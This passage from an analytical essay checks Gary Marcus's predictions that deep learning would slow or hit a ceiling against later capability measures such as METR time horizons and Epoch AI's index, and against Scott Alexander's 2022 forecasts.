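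Marcus has also continued to take credit for the rate claim. In early 2025 his Twitter profile read "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out", according to the LessWrong post. He wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that scaling had run out "like I said it would". He told Hoffmann that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the 2022 essay, though Marcus's own 2018 paper opens with a remark by Chollet that contains it. Perhaps he meant that he was the first to apply it to language models.

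In a 2025 article for Fortune, he quoted the two paragraphs of the essay that he now considered central. In them he had written that the measures that improved with scale do not capture comprehension, and that scaling laws might not hold forever. He ended the quotation just before the sentence about already running into limits, which was the easiest to refute. The claims he quoted have held up better than the one he left out, though he sometimes returns to it in his newsletter.

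### Did progress slow down?

Evidence against Marcus's March 2022 claim about the rate of progress came within five months, when OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August. In February 2025, Marcus conceded in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that there had been "one more huge advance", and said he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps would come. That fits the "may" and "perhaps" in the text of the 2022 essay, but not its title.

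METR's time horizons cover most of the period. In 2019, GPT-2 could complete tasks of about two seconds half the time, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. That is more than 14 doublings in seven years, or about one every six months. The doublings came faster after 2023 than before, so on this measure progress sped up after each of the four texts. One could fairly object that the 2018 and 2020 claims were about photographs and translation, which METR doesn't test. For photographs, progress on the standard benchmark did slow for a while, as Piekniewski wrote.

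Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. It provides little information about the years before GPT-4, but it is a good test of what Marcus wrote later. In *CONFIRMED*, from November 2024, Marcus wrote that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns and that he had first seen direct evidence of this in April. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen's complaint that more processors were bringing no improvement in intelligence, and a report that GPT improvements were slowing down with OpenAI's next model, Orion. Epoch AI's analysis instead found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

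Both could be right. Simply enlarging pretrained models seems to have improved them less than developers had hoped, but reinforcement learning and long written reasoning more than made up for it. The claim that progress would slow therefore has some support if it is limited to that one way of improving models. The essay's title made the claim about deep learning as a whole, and the evidence is against it.

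Benchmarks also don't last as long as they used to. Programs took eight years to pass 90 percent on Levesque's pronoun sentences, and five years to reach a similar level on Chollet's first set of puzzles. The hardest part of FrontierMath lasted 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 about six. This is weaker evidence than the other two measures, because developers now spend far more on each new test, and programs can quickly pass a test that suits the current training method.

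In 2025, Marcus offered another sign of a slowdown. He reasoned that if scaling ran out, several companies would reach roughly the same level and have to compete on price. DeepSeek more or less matched OpenAI's o1, and prices fell. But this doesn't establish a slowdown, because companies can also reach similar levels while all of them are advancing fast, if the followers copy quickly. Prices would fall in that case too, since repeating an old result gets cheaper every year.

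All these measures leave out a lot, because they consist of tasks that a computer can score or that experts have written down in advance, mostly in software, mathematics and question answering. Marcus made this objection himself, writing that reasoning models were better "in certain domains such as coding and math" rather than across the board, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. A composite index built mainly from such tests would exaggerate general progress. None of the three measures would show a lack of progress in robots, in learning on the job, or in handling a vague request from a colleague. Naam's comparison with the use of AI inside companies, which found much shorter tasks and slower growth, is a reason to take this objection seriously.

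The measures also track progress per year, regardless of spending. Developers have multiplied their compute and spending since 2018, so progress per dollar spent on the largest training run could have fallen even as progress per year rose. Anyone who meant "diminishing returns" in the economist's sense was right from the start, but that claim implied nothing about when progress would slow.

### Has anything reached the ceiling?

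Claims about the rate of progress can be checked once the dates they cover have passed. A claim that a method will never reach a certain level can be refuted by a system that uses the method and reaches that level. Each year without such a system makes the claim a little more plausible but never proves it.

Scott Alexander raised this difficulty with Marcus in a June 2022 essay for Astral Codex Ten. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion, but called this figure "irresponsible" because brains and networks don't map neatly onto each other. He supposed that GPT-2 could solve 20 percent of all the reasoning problems one might ask a person and GPT-3 could solve 40 percent, and asked why some later model couldn't solve them all. Marcus agreed that each version was better than the last,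 so he needed a reason for the improvement to stop below human level.

Marcus's reason was that the models lacked an internal model of the world, and that more data only hid the lack. Alexander doubted that ridiculous mistakes showed the models were missing a part. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. Young children presumably aren't missing a part of the brain that they will grow later. They do the same things as adults, only worse. A test of one child is weak evidence, but it does make it harder to infer a permanent limit from silly errors. Alexander thought the chance that a network would develop the missing ability as it grew was close to even.

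As the two curves show, neither man could settle this by pointing to the trend. Marcus couldn't infer a ceiling from GPT-3's mistakes, and Alexander couldn't rule one out based on the improvement between two models.

Alexander did give probabilities, which makes his side easier to check. He was 97 percent confident that a language model based on deep learning would be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission, before 2030. Marcus's "one more huge advance" settled that one. He gave 66 percent to a model that would, by the same date, make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. His three remaining forecasts were about the method:

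| When most people agree that general intelligence exists, it will | Alexander's probability in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
| Also do without deliberately added neurosymbolic systems of Marcus's kind | 66% |
| Do without any further paradigm shift, apart from additions such as sensors and longer memory | 40% |

This breakdown is useful because the meaning of "deep learning" has changed during the debate. In 2018 Marcus defined it, in its main use, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns with many-layered networks trained on sample data. Most training then used labels. But he also considered networks that learn without labels, by predicting the next frame of a film, and expected them to still need a lot of data and to lack explicit variables. Language models learn from text in much the same way, so his claim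 covers them.

By the time he looked back, the claim had narrowed to "pure scaling" of language models, and he treated newer systems as examples of the approach he favored. He counted DeepSeek-R1 as partly neurosymbolic because its training used a rule-based reward to verify some answers, and Claude Code because it runs programs and relies on ordinary software around the model. But R1's rules are part of its training, and the finished model is a neural network that writes tokens. By his standard, a network that learned arithmetic from a teacher with a calculator would also be partly neurosymbolic.

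The narrow ceiling claim is probably true. Larger pretrained models without reasoning training made little progress on Chollet's puzzles over four years, and nobody now proposes to reach general intelligence with them alone. But developers have moved on from such systems, so the claim rules out little that they are still trying. The broad claim, that neural networks trained on data can't reach general intelligence unless people build symbols into them, matters more and is still open. After GPT-5 came out, Marcus wrote in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* that deep learning had hit a wall on reasoning, hallucination and factuality "at least until some new technique is invented", a claim that no result could contradict if every technique that helps counts as new.

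Opinion has moved towards the narrow claim. In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the large majority who doubted scaling were asked about a ceiling, not about whether progress would slow. Marcus noted the same year that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had repeated almost word for word Marcus's point that scaling laws are not laws of physics. In a New York Times article that Mind Matters quotes, Marcus called scaling a "speculative and unproven hypothesis" in which technology leaders had put far too much faith.

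Altman's remarks show that someone could expect a final limit without expecting progress to slow soon. At the Cambridge Union in November 2023, he said that a system able to discover new physics would need another breakthrough. Marcus presented this as a conversion to his side. But a reader pointed out that Altman had also said that developers could push language models "quite a lot" further, and that the peak of the hill they were climbing was still far away. Marcus appears to have conceded in reply that Altman was "not really full Gary Marcus", though he called the change a big one.

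By 2026 the best-known skeptics had mostly settled on claiming a final limit rather than slower progress. LeCun granted that language models excel at coding and mathematics but still called them a dead end for humanlike intelligence. Marcus cited Claude Code, one of the most capable products of the boom, as evidence that he had been right about what AI would need.
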